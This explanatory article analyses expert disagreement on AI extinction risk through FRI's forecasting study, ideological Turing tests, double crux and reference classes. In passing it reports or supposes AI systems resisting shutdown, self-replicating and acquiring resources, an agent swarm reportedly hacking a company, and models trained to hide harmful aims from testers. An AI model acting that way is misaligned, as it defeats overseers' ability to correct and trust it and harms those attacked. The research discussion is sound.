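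The concerned participants disagreed on what a finding would mean. Some thought it would bring the danger closer. Others, like Frank in the example about shutdown, thought it would show evaluators doing their job, and a few thought the two effects might cancel out. Only one skeptic said the abilities were probably not dangerous. James (also a pseudonym) pointed out that models might have them only barely, that nothing in the question required them to harm anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards.

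Because of such differences, the question matters far more to some pairs than to others. For example, a skeptic called Flint put the chance of a finding at 1%, and a concerned participant called Riley put it at 55%. Learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by 23%. For many other pairs it would make no difference, and for a few it would widen the disagreement.

### A question that would drive the groups apart

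FRI also asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk. (Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The question illustrates divergence well. The median pair was Riley, at 30%, and a skeptic called Claire, at 0.0000001%.

Riley put the chance of such a change of mind at 20%. Riley's forecast would drop to 15% if it happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire put the chance at 1% and would keep the same forecast either way. The compromise probability g is 4.8%, and by the logarithmic measure the expected disagreement grows by 10.33%, from 30 points to about 33.

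This is the result for Blake and Yael turned around. In both pairs the skeptic hardly moves, so the change in the gap depends almost entirely on the concerned participant. It is roughly

(g − the concerned participant's P(C)) × (their risk given C − their risk given not-C)

For Yael this is (0.222 − 0.315) × 11.1 points, a narrowing of about 1.0. For Riley it is (0.048 − 0.2) × (−18.8) points, a widening of about 2.9. In both cases the skeptic thinks the event is less likely than the concerned participant does. The gap narrows if the event would be bad news and widens if it would be good news, because the concerned participant will be relieved when expected bad news doesn't arrive and disappointed when expected good news doesn't.

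Riley, like Yael, expects no change in the gap on average. A consistent forecaster cannot expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, so the expected narrowing or widening in these two pairs comes almost entirely from disagreement within each pair about how likely the event is.

### What each side would learn from

The table shows the questions that were most informative for one group or the other. All figures are group medians, with the concerned group first. The last column gives the value of information as a share of the maximum.

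| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned team accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
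| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% |

The two groups' lists of questions barely overlap. The concerned wanted to know whether alignment is working, while the skeptics wanted to know whether anything will be able to kill everyone and whether AI systems will seek power. Research that answered one group's questions would do little to persuade the other. This is evidence against the view that both sides have the same model of the danger and differ over only one or two facts.

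The forecasts about a solution to alignment are the clearest example. Both groups gave a solution a 5% chance. If one were found, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Someone who already thinks AI is unlikely to develop dangerous goals has little reason to lower their estimate because people have learned to prevent them.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimate at all. One of them, Gus, said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned would have learned something from superforecasters changing their minds, but much less than from alignment researchers doing so. People may follow their peers out of loyalty,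 but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. Either way, the pattern fits the earlier point that distrust can keep people in disagreement even if they want the same things.

The median participant in both groups would not have changed their estimate on learning that American economic growth had averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, that AI had become a partisan issue, or that the government required tests of AI systems before release, although these topics are prominent in the public debate. Poor wording may explain some of these results. For example, both groups considered it important whether AI systems with very different aims tend to seek power and resources, but they ignored a question about published demonstrations of this. One participant thought such demonstrations were too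 easy to produce.

With 11 people in each group, some of the ranking is also due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by drawing many random samples from their participants. The concerned group's top questions kept their places. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order of most of the others was mainly noise.

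If each participant could learn the answer to only their own best question, the median share of the maximum would be 5.29% for the concerned and 9.53% for the skeptics. For a concerned person who puts the risk at 25%, a share of 5.29% is like learning whether an event with a 20% chance will happen, where the risk falls to about 6% if it does and rises to almost 30% if it doesn't. So most people could name something that would matter to them, but nobody could name a near-term event that would matter much to both sides.

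### Agreement over a thousand years

Near-term events explain little of the disagreement, so it may be about what happens later. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of severe harm from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10) within a thousand years. Their answers for each period show where they differ.

| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
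|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this time | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%, but they allow a rough conditional forecast that FRI did not ask for. If humanity reaches 2100 without severe harm, the concerned group's figures imply about a 6% chance of harm after that (4 of the remaining 65 percentage points). The skeptics' figures imply a chance of about a third (32 of 92), which makes them the more worried group in this scenario.

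The reversal is further evidence that the concerned are not simply gloomier. It makes more sense if they see the arrival of very advanced AI as a test that humanity will pass or fail within a few decades, while the skeptics see a slower danger. This reading fits the groups' median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future, which are four centuries apart. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

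Both groups thought AI that beats humans at most cognitive work was about 90% likely by 2100, so its arrival is not the crux either. If a catastrophe requires such AI, we can estimate the risk given that it exists by dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its probability that the AI will exist. This gives 20% / 0.88, or about 23%, for the concerned, and 0.12% / 0.9, or 0.13%, for the skeptics.

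The skeptics gave several reasons why so much could go right after that. Many important tasks might still need people, as the last remaining problems in self-driving have. Physical skills might lag behind mental ones, and an AI without them would struggle to take control of resources. People might decide not to use the AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used in 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned. The concerned replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act through people and computer networks without robots.

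The groups were also much closer about some causes of extinction than others. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 0.5%, about 17 times the skeptics' 0.03%. For AI causing it intentionally, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, the skeptics' median was higher than the concerned group's, at 4% against 2%.

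Most of the dispute is therefore about two factual questions, how fast AI will gain power and whether it will acquire goals that lead it to kill people. But the groups expect much of the decisive evidence to come after 2030, and someone who doubts that AI will have dangerous goals may keep doubting until AI has acted on them.

### The break-in of 2026 as a test

The conditional forecasts also allow a test that few studies of belief can make, because participants stated in advance what they would think if certain events happened. If a skeptic forecast 1% if METR made a certain finding, and still forecasts 0.1% after METR makes it, then either other news has reassured them or they are not updating on the evidence as they said they would. The second is what we should expect from people whose hopes control their beliefs, since they should find it easier to say they would change their minds than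 to do it.

The Los Angeles Times reported that a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company in summer 2026. The hack bears on several of the questions. The closest match is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems that cost at least $10 million, after the system had shown "power-seeking behavior". FRI's list of such behavior includes autonomous cyberattacks, so the hack seems to meet that part of the question. The rest depends on whether OpenAI tried to disable the system itself or only stopped the running agents, and on whether a judge would treat those as different.

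If the event did count, the forecasts imply that both sides should have become more worried. The median risk given such a shutdown was 30% for the concerned and 0.20% for the skeptics, compared with 17.8% and 0.12% without one. The gap would be wider than before, as it would be for Blake and Yael after a finding by METR. A wider gap after the break-in would therefore not show that either side had ignored it.

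The break-in would not by itself settle the question about METR, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, in real conditions or a close simulation of them. It would also have to be far more destructive to count as the warning that would have alarmed the skeptics most. That warning is an AI-caused event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion in damage within three days, followed within three years by one at least ten times as bad. The median skeptic put the chance of this at about 0.25%, and would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 1.3% if it happened.

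FRI can use another calculation to check who was better at predicting surprises. It combined the skeptics' views of what a finding by METR would mean with the concerned group's probability that METR will make such a finding. With that probability, the skeptics should expect to learn about 120 times as much from the question as they think they will, and the question rises from eighth to second place on their list. Rosenberg and colleagues describe such differences as an opportunity for the two camps to bet with each other.

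The participants made these forecasts in 2023, so the published data don't include their reactions to the break-in. To find out whether they changed their risk estimates as they had forecast, FRI would have to ask the same 22 people first whether the break-in met the question's conditions, and then what they now think the risk is. Asking only about the risk would mix the effect of the break-in with that of three years of other news.

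## Ideological Turing tests and double crux

Conditional forecasts are useful only if people know their own reasons, and the two sides' forecasts can be compared fairly only if each side understands what the other is claiming. There are two methods for checking this. In an ideological Turing test, someone tries to state an opposing view so well that its holders think the statement came from one of them. In a double crux conversation, two opponents look together for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

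### The test and its pass mark

In the original Turing test, a computer passes if a human judge who chats with it can't reliably tell it from a person. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea in a 2011 Econlib post. Paul Krugman, another economist, had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. To test this, Caplan suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

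In an ideological Turing test on AI risk, concerned and skeptical writers would each answer the same questions twice, once sincerely and once as they think an opponent would. Concerned judges would read all the anonymized answers that argue for concern and mark each one as genuine or fake. Skeptical judges would do the same with the skeptical answers.

The pass mark should depend on how often judges recognize their own side. Suppose the concerned judges accept 70% of the answers that concerned writers wrote sincerely. A skeptic who imitated them perfectly would also score 70%. If the judges accept 65% of the skeptics' imitations, the imitations are almost as convincing as the sincere answers. With 200 verdicts on each kind of answer, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, but a gap of 20 points would mean that the skeptics were getting something wrong.

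The judges also must not know the writer's real views. In the Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian describes trying to write liberal arguments for readers who already knew his politics. More of them thought he had failed than succeeded. He thought this was partly because they were on guard and partly because his writing lacked the aggressive rhetoric they expected. Someone who understands an argument can therefore fail the test because of their tone.

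### What a pass rules out

Frank thinks reports of AI models resisting shutdown are mostly a sign that evaluators are vigilant, while Eva thinks they are a bad sign. If Frank can write Eva's argument so well that people who agree with her take him for one of them, then misunderstanding her isn't the reason he is calm. But he may still have different background beliefs about evaluators. Ben could write a perfect case for Ana's safety test, including her view that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the delay, and still think it would be only 5 times as bad. Passing an ideological Turing test rules out misunderstanding as the cause of a disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the cause is values, priors or epistemic standards.

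Caplan drew a stronger conclusion, that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. If both sides pass, this counts equally against both. If only one side passes, its members may simply have heard the other side's case more often. A commenter on his post suggested that people with minority views have an advantage, because they learn the majority's views by living among people who hold them.

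Results from politics suggest that many people can pass. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study of 1,648 participants in which members of each party could convincingly imitate the other, though writers had only 100 words to explain why they were a Democrat or a Republican. A 1972 study described by Econlib found that imitators did worse than real adherents. Students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements that they thought typical hawks and typical doves would endorse. Other hawks rejected more of the hawk statements if doves had written them, and other doves rejected more of the dove statements if hawks had written them.

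Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) measured open-mindedness in Britain in *The ideological turing test*, using arguments about Brexit, COVID-19 vaccination and veganism. According to a summary by Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, 600 people wrote arguments for their own side and the other side, and 1,200 others rated them blind. Between 54% and 71% of the arguments written for the other side passed by a relative standard, depending on the topic and side. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

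If political opponents can imitate each other this well, it would not be surprising for people who have argued about AI for weeks to pass too. Passing would show little about how deeply they understand each other, because people can memorize the usual arguments. In a harder test, each side would predict how the other will react to an event that neither has discussed yet.

### How well the two sides summarized each other

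There seems to be no published ideological Turing test on AI risk with blind judges, either human or AI. The closest is a survey at the end of FRI's adversarial collaboration, in which Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants for the three best arguments on each side. The table lists the main arguments each side gave for its own view and shows whether the other side's summary included them.

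| Argument | Given by | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100 | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| Humans will probably learn to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI will want to harm many people | Skeptics | Not as a separate point |
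| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Skeptics | Not as a separate point |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | Not as a separate point |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek power and resources | Concerned | Yes |
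| Nobody knows how to align AI with human goals | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the summaries mostly matched. Some participants also got the tone right. Blake, a skeptic who put the risk at about 0.2%, wrote as a member of the concerned group: "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument".

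The concerned group's summary leaves out two skeptical arguments, one about whether AI will want to harm people and one about how soon it could. The conditional forecasts pointed to the same two questions as the main source of the disagreement. The overlap may be a coincidence, since each person could name only three arguments and some of the concerned mentioned these points in passing. Zoe, for example, wrote that killing everyone "probably requires that the AI actively wants to kill everyone".

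The skeptics named precaution as one of the best arguments for concern much more often than the concerned did. On this argument, we should be very careful about extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are unlikely, so it is about how to weigh outcomes. The concerned mostly argued that the probability of such scenarios is high. The skeptics may therefore see the dispute as more about values than the concerned do, or they may have named the argument they found most persuasive.

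Rosenberg and colleagues knew who had written each answer when they compared the lists, and no concerned participant had to pick out a skeptic's imitation, so the survey was not a blind test. The participants had also spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, so they could have repeated them from memory.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

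### Double crux step by step

The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux to make disagreements more productive. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) explains that two people who disagree about a statement A look for another statement B that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about A. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a later chapter for the Center's handbook, gives five steps. Here is how two invented people, Nadia and Omar, might follow them.

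1. Find a disagreement. Nadia thinks governments should pause AI development, and Omar thinks they shouldn't.
2. Make it concrete. They agree that "pause" means a one-year ban on training any model with more computing power than the largest existing one.
3. Look for cruxes. Nadia wants a pause because she thinks a model could hide dangerous aims from the people testing it. Omar opposes it because he thinks the tests would catch such a model. Each would switch sides if the other were right about the tests.
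4. Imagine the answer. Nadia pictures the tests catching every dangerous model and notices that she would still worry, because a company in a hurry might allow only a few days for testing. They add a time limit of two weeks.
5. Repeat. "Would catch" is still vague, so they design an experiment. A laboratory trains 20 models and secretly gives ten of them a harmful aim and the habit of hiding it. Testers who don't know which ones have two weeks to find them.

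Nadia and Omar agree that if the testers find at least nine of the ten, with no more than one false accusation, Nadia will oppose the pause, and otherwise Omar will support it. Omar expects the testers to find nine or ten, and Nadia expects about four. They still disagree, but Sabien would count the conversation as a success because they now accept the same if-then statements. Their disagreement is about evidence, and they know which evidence they need.

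The second step matters because people often use the same words for different things. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent of the CIA, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report and turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%. In the same way, two people can seem to share a crux when they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a skeptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically counts.

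### A conversation that ends in a question of value

Suppose Nadia discusses the same pause with Lars, who shares all her factual beliefs. Both think the chance of extinction is 1% and that a pause would remove a tenth of it. That is a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8 billion people, or 8 million lives saved in expectation. Both also think that AI will lead to new medicines and that delaying them by a year would cause 20 million deaths.

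Lars opposes the pause because 20 million is more than 8 million. Nadia also counts the people who would live in later centuries. Even if they outnumbered people alive today by only ten to one, the pause would save 88 million expected lives, so she supports it.

They look for a crux, and Lars says he would change his mind if he thought we owed anything to people who may never be born. Nadia says she would change hers if she thought we didn't. This is a double crux, but no experiment can settle it because they disagree about values. They could try to persuade each other with philosophical arguments or compromise on a shorter pause.

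Where a conversation ends can therefore show what kind of disagreement two people have, which a survey of group averages can't. But the method favors factual end points. Sabien's chapter assumes that two people who disagree "must have different underlying beliefs" if both are moral, intelligent and capable of mature reasoning, and it encourages them to look for a checkable fact or an experiment. A commenter on the original *Double Crux* post objected that its example, whether middle school students should wear uniforms, has no objectively true answer, because it depends on what "should" means. Another replied that people can usually restate such claims in more precise terms.

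Because of this bias, a conversation that ends in a question of value is stronger evidence than one that ends in a question of fact. Suppose conversations end in a question of fact 90% of the time when the disagreement comes from evidence and 50% of the time when it comes from values, and otherwise end in a question of value. A factual ending then favors the evidence explanation by a ratio of only 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while a value ending favors the values explanation by a ratio of 5 (0.5/0.1).

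Some conversations would end in neither. Omar might say that he could never learn anything about ordinary models from an experiment on deliberately corrupted ones. Another commenter asked what happens when two people have such different rules for deciding what to believe that every crux leads back to those rules. The post offers no procedure for resolving such disagreements.

### When the stated crux is not the real reason

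Suppose a laboratory runs the experiment and the testers find only four of the ten models. Omar still opposes the pause, saying that the hidden aims were artificial. He may have honestly noticed a flaw that he had overlooked. Or the tests may never have been his real reason, and he may oppose the pause because he owns shares in an AI company or dislikes government regulation. In that case his crux was a rationalization, a respectable reason he gave in place of the real one.

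Sabien expects that people will sometimes check B and find that their belief in A hasn't changed, which reveals that they had other reasons they never stated. People trying to win an argument may also hide their true crux in a long list of supporting points so that their opponent wastes time on the others. A commenter on the original post thought feelings are very often the main crux. For instance, someone who argues that uniforms make students feel better about themselves may be remembering that they would have felt better in a uniform.

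The formula for conditional forecasts also allows a check before any experiment. Let A be "a pause is unnecessary" and B be "the tests would catch dangerous models". If B is a strict crux for Omar, he would give up A entirely without it, so P(A given not-B) is zero and P(A) can't be higher than P(B). Suppose he says he is 90% sure of A but only 60% sure of B. Even if he were certain of A given B, P(A given not-B) would have to be (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4, or 75%. He would still be fairly confident that a pause is unnecessary if the tests wouldn't catch dangerous models, so the tests are at most one of his reasons. He isn't necessarily being dishonest, since people are often bad at stating their confidence, but Nadia can ask what his other reasons are.

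Many beliefs have no single crux. In the original post, Sabien mentions people who have "something like eight co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support their view, so refuting one would not change it. This may partly explain why FRI's participants, after weeks of looking, found no question that would close more than about a twentieth of the median pair's disagreement.

### Does double crux work?

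Sabien acknowledges in the handbook chapter that the method "has yet to receive formal study". But the Center gave participants questionnaires after its workshop classes, where pairs had about 20 minutes to try the method on a disagreement of their own. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. They gave the value of the conversation an average rating of 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.6 for those who hadn't found one.

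These ratings have no comparison group and come from people who chose to attend a workshop on reasoning. The small difference between 8.1 and 7.6 suggests that people enjoyed the conversation whether or not they found a crux. One commenter on Sabien's post suspected that the cruxes matter less than having a goal other than winning.

Workshop pairs probably also have more in common than the two sides of the AI debate. One disagreement that a member of the Center's staff listed as suited to double crux was whether to revive an online forum or build a new one. People who disagree about this probably want much the same thing, so the method's success with them is weak evidence of how well it would work on a conflict of values.

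Few public records exist of named people looking for cruxes about AI risk. The best known are from late 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, held written discussions with Richard Ngo of OpenAI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He and Ngo discussed at length why alignment might be hard but did not reach agreement. He and Christiano looked for a prediction that would separate their views of how suddenly AI will advance. One candidate was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%.

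In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level scores. This favors Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by a ratio of at least 2, which would move someone undecided between the two men from 50% to about 67% or higher. It is rare for a recorded disagreement about AI to lead to a question that gets answered, as this one did. But the question was about the speed of progress, and someone could agree with Yudkowsky about that without accepting his view of the danger.

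*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, a forum post, proposes a randomized trial of double crux. Participants would state their credences for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, such as how many miles of road there are in Africa. The organizer would pair people who disagree and randomly assign the pairs to three groups. One group would get no advice, another general advice on talking to people who disagree, and the third a short online course in double crux. After at least 30 minutes of conversation, everyone would state their credences again and receive a payment based on their accuracy.

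Including the group with general advice would test the commenter's suspicion. If that group did as well as the double crux group, searching for cruxes would add nothing beyond being cooperative and curious. The experiment planned in the post would also measure learning separately from convergence, because two people can converge on a wrong answer. Someone whose credence in the correct answer rises from 20% to 50% has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, the same update that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would produce.

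Nobody seems to have published results from this or any other controlled trial of double crux. Even a good result on road lengths would not show that the method works on AI risk, where nobody can look up the answer. Researchers could instead pair concerned people with skeptics, randomly assign each pair to a double crux conversation or an ordinary one, and have raters who don't know which method was used classify whether each conversation ended in a question of fact or of value. If many more of the ordinary conversations ended in questions of value, that would suggest that double crux steers people toward factual questions, and that the factual cruxes people report after using it are weak evidence about why they disagree.

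## Priors, reference classes and standards of evidence

If Omar says that he could never learn anything about ordinary AI models from an experiment on deliberately corrupted ones, he and Nadia disagree about what counts as evidence. Neither more data nor a compromise between their goals will settle that. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that much of the dispute in their 2023 adversarial collaboration was of this kind, and that it extended to topics other than AI.

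### What each side took for granted

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics and the concerned both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans will go on living alongside something smarter than themselves.

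The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that new technologies take years to spread, and that people would react to an AI that caused harm. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake thought that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except where the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus distrusted all thought experiments after discussing many of them at college.

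The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide. Wesley's case for worry was that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they are making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. Wesley didn't think this case needed a long chain of theory.

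Both groups knew their methods had limits. The concerned group recognized that people have often predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the skeptics that unusual events have no perfect precedents.

These findings are less secure than the forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues drew them from participants' comments and calls, did not measure anyone's trust in theory, and said a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. They do not know why the groups reason differently, and suggest knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, so they may be more conscientious, and some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned participants are more open to new experiences. But the groups also had different professional backgrounds,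 which could explain all of these differences.

Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* claims more broadly that one temperament shapes people's views on machine consciousness, regulation and the dangers of AI. Some people trust formal arguments more than accumulated practice, and some see uncertainty as a reason to act while others see it as a reason to wait. The article gives no data, but the idea is testable. Rosenberg and colleagues want to find out whether skeptics and concerned people also differ over theoretical arguments in other debates. If skeptics distrust many-step arguments only about AI, or concerned people trust them only about AI, they seem to be defending a conclusion more than applying a general standard of evidence.

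### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate a probability. An insurer might estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many sets, which can give different estimates. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, does not avoid the problem, because people still have to decide which facts should constrain their credences.

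Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. The table applies the rule to three classes that participants in the collaboration had in mind. It assumes humanity is 300,000 years old, and the counts for animals are invented round numbers.

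| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries that humans have existed | 3,000 | 0 | 1/3,002, or 0.03% |
| Species of large mammals that met humans | 100 | 50 | 51/102, or 50% |
| Species of all animals that met humans | 100 | 2 | 3/102, or 2.9% |

Blake's argument suggests the class of all animals. He asked who would go to the trouble of hunting down every last cockroach.

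The two animal classes apply only if AI becomes more capable than humans. Both groups see about a 90% chance that AI will beat humans at most cognitive work by 2100. With that figure, large mammals imply a 45% risk of extinction and animals in general imply 2.6%. The odds from the large mammals are about 2,500 times the odds from the human centuries, while the two groups' final forecasts differ by a factor of 210. Two people who start from different classes could therefore end up as far apart as the concerned and the skeptics.

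People can also combine reference classes. Someone who gives the large mammals a weight of 44% and the human centuries the rest gets a risk of 20%, the concerned group's median. To get the skeptics' 0.12%, they would have to give the large mammals a weight of about 0.2%. A weight of 5% would give a risk of 2.3%. Wesley argued along these lines that the variety of reference classes should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

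A skeptic can answer that the comparison with large mammals deserves almost no weight, because those mammals did not design humans, train them or have a way to switch them off. Whether AI systems are like a rival species or like a tool is partly an empirical question, so evidence about their behavior could change how much weight each comparison deserves.

Statistical tools offer little help in choosing a reference class for AI risk. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that they can minimize the problem for people who predict many individual probabilities at once, but can't solve it for a single case. They could therefore help an insurer with thousands of drivers, but there is only one transition to advanced AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that data on the harm AI has done so far would not help either. AI has caused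 too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems and not the future ones that people worry about.

### Which outcome needs many things to happen?

Three skeptics said they disagreed with the concerned mainly about how many steps lie between today's AI and extinction. Teshi, a concerned participant, described the two ways of thinking as "default-success", in which people survive unless a series of things goes wrong, and "default-failure", in which people die out unless a series of things goes right.

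Suppose a skeptic thinks extinction by 2100 requires that AI becomes powerful enough to cause it (50%), that the AI's goals conflict with human survival (20%), that humans fail to stop it in time (20%) and that it succeeds in killing everyone (10%). Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of extinction. A concerned person thinks survival requires that researchers learn to align AI (50%), that every leading developer uses their methods (70%) and that nobody later builds a dangerous system (80%). Multiplying these gives a 28% chance of survival, which leaves a 72% chance of catastrophe.

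The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two estimates can't both be right about the same future. If extinction requires all four of the skeptic's steps, then survival requires only one of them to fail, so the concerned person must think some of the steps are much more likely than the skeptic does.

One reason could be that the steps depend on each other, so the probability of each has to assume that the earlier ones have happened. A powerful AI whose goals conflict with human goals would probably try to avoid notice, so the chance that humans fail to stop it might be 60% instead of 20%. If they did fail, the chance that it kills everyone might be 50% instead of 10%. The total probability would then rise from 0.2% to 3%.

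The danger might also arise more than once. If 50 powerful systems each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. The skeptics could object that people would learn from near misses. If AI progresses gradually, other systems almost as capable as the dangerous one may also have reasons to stop it. The concerned and the skeptics thus disagree partly over questions of fact, namely how independent the risks are and how well people would learn between them.

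People are also unsure of the probability of each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities, allowing for wide uncertainty in each. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. He warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

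For example, suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average for each step is 25.5%, so the average risk is 6.5%. But in three of the four possible combinations the risk is 0.5% or less, and in the fourth it is 25%. Someone who maximizes expected utility should still act on the 6.5%. The spread matters for research because finding out which combination is real would be very valuable.

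### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not act on any of these probabilities. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. Induction from past cases fails because human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Deduction from a theory works for asteroids, because researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and calculate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the high end of the AI experts' estimates (12%) was at least 100 times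 the low end of the superforecasters'.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trust in someone's estimate of AI extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction. Ordinary scores also barely penalize people who overestimate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events that are less likely than that, and only slightly even there. With the logarithmic score, their average scores differ by about 0.01², or 0.0001, while the scores on individual events vary far more. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show who is better. With the Brier score, which uses squared error, it would take about a trillion.

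A tournament of rare events could expose people who greatly overestimate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in inferring that nobody could detect this habit, because their calculation uses average scores over events of every kind. If someone gave a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events that were really one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If the forecasts were right, about three would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Such a tournament would not show that skill at forecasting rare events carries over to AI.

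Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. Researchers who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to the AI safety community. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons for underestimation, but they leave these aside because the people who want to restrict AI are the ones relying on high estimates, and they think the burden of proof lies with those people.

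When Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026, they added that forecasters don't intend to mislead and that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good. They object to the use of p(doom) by policymakers, who may assume that a validated method produced it. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

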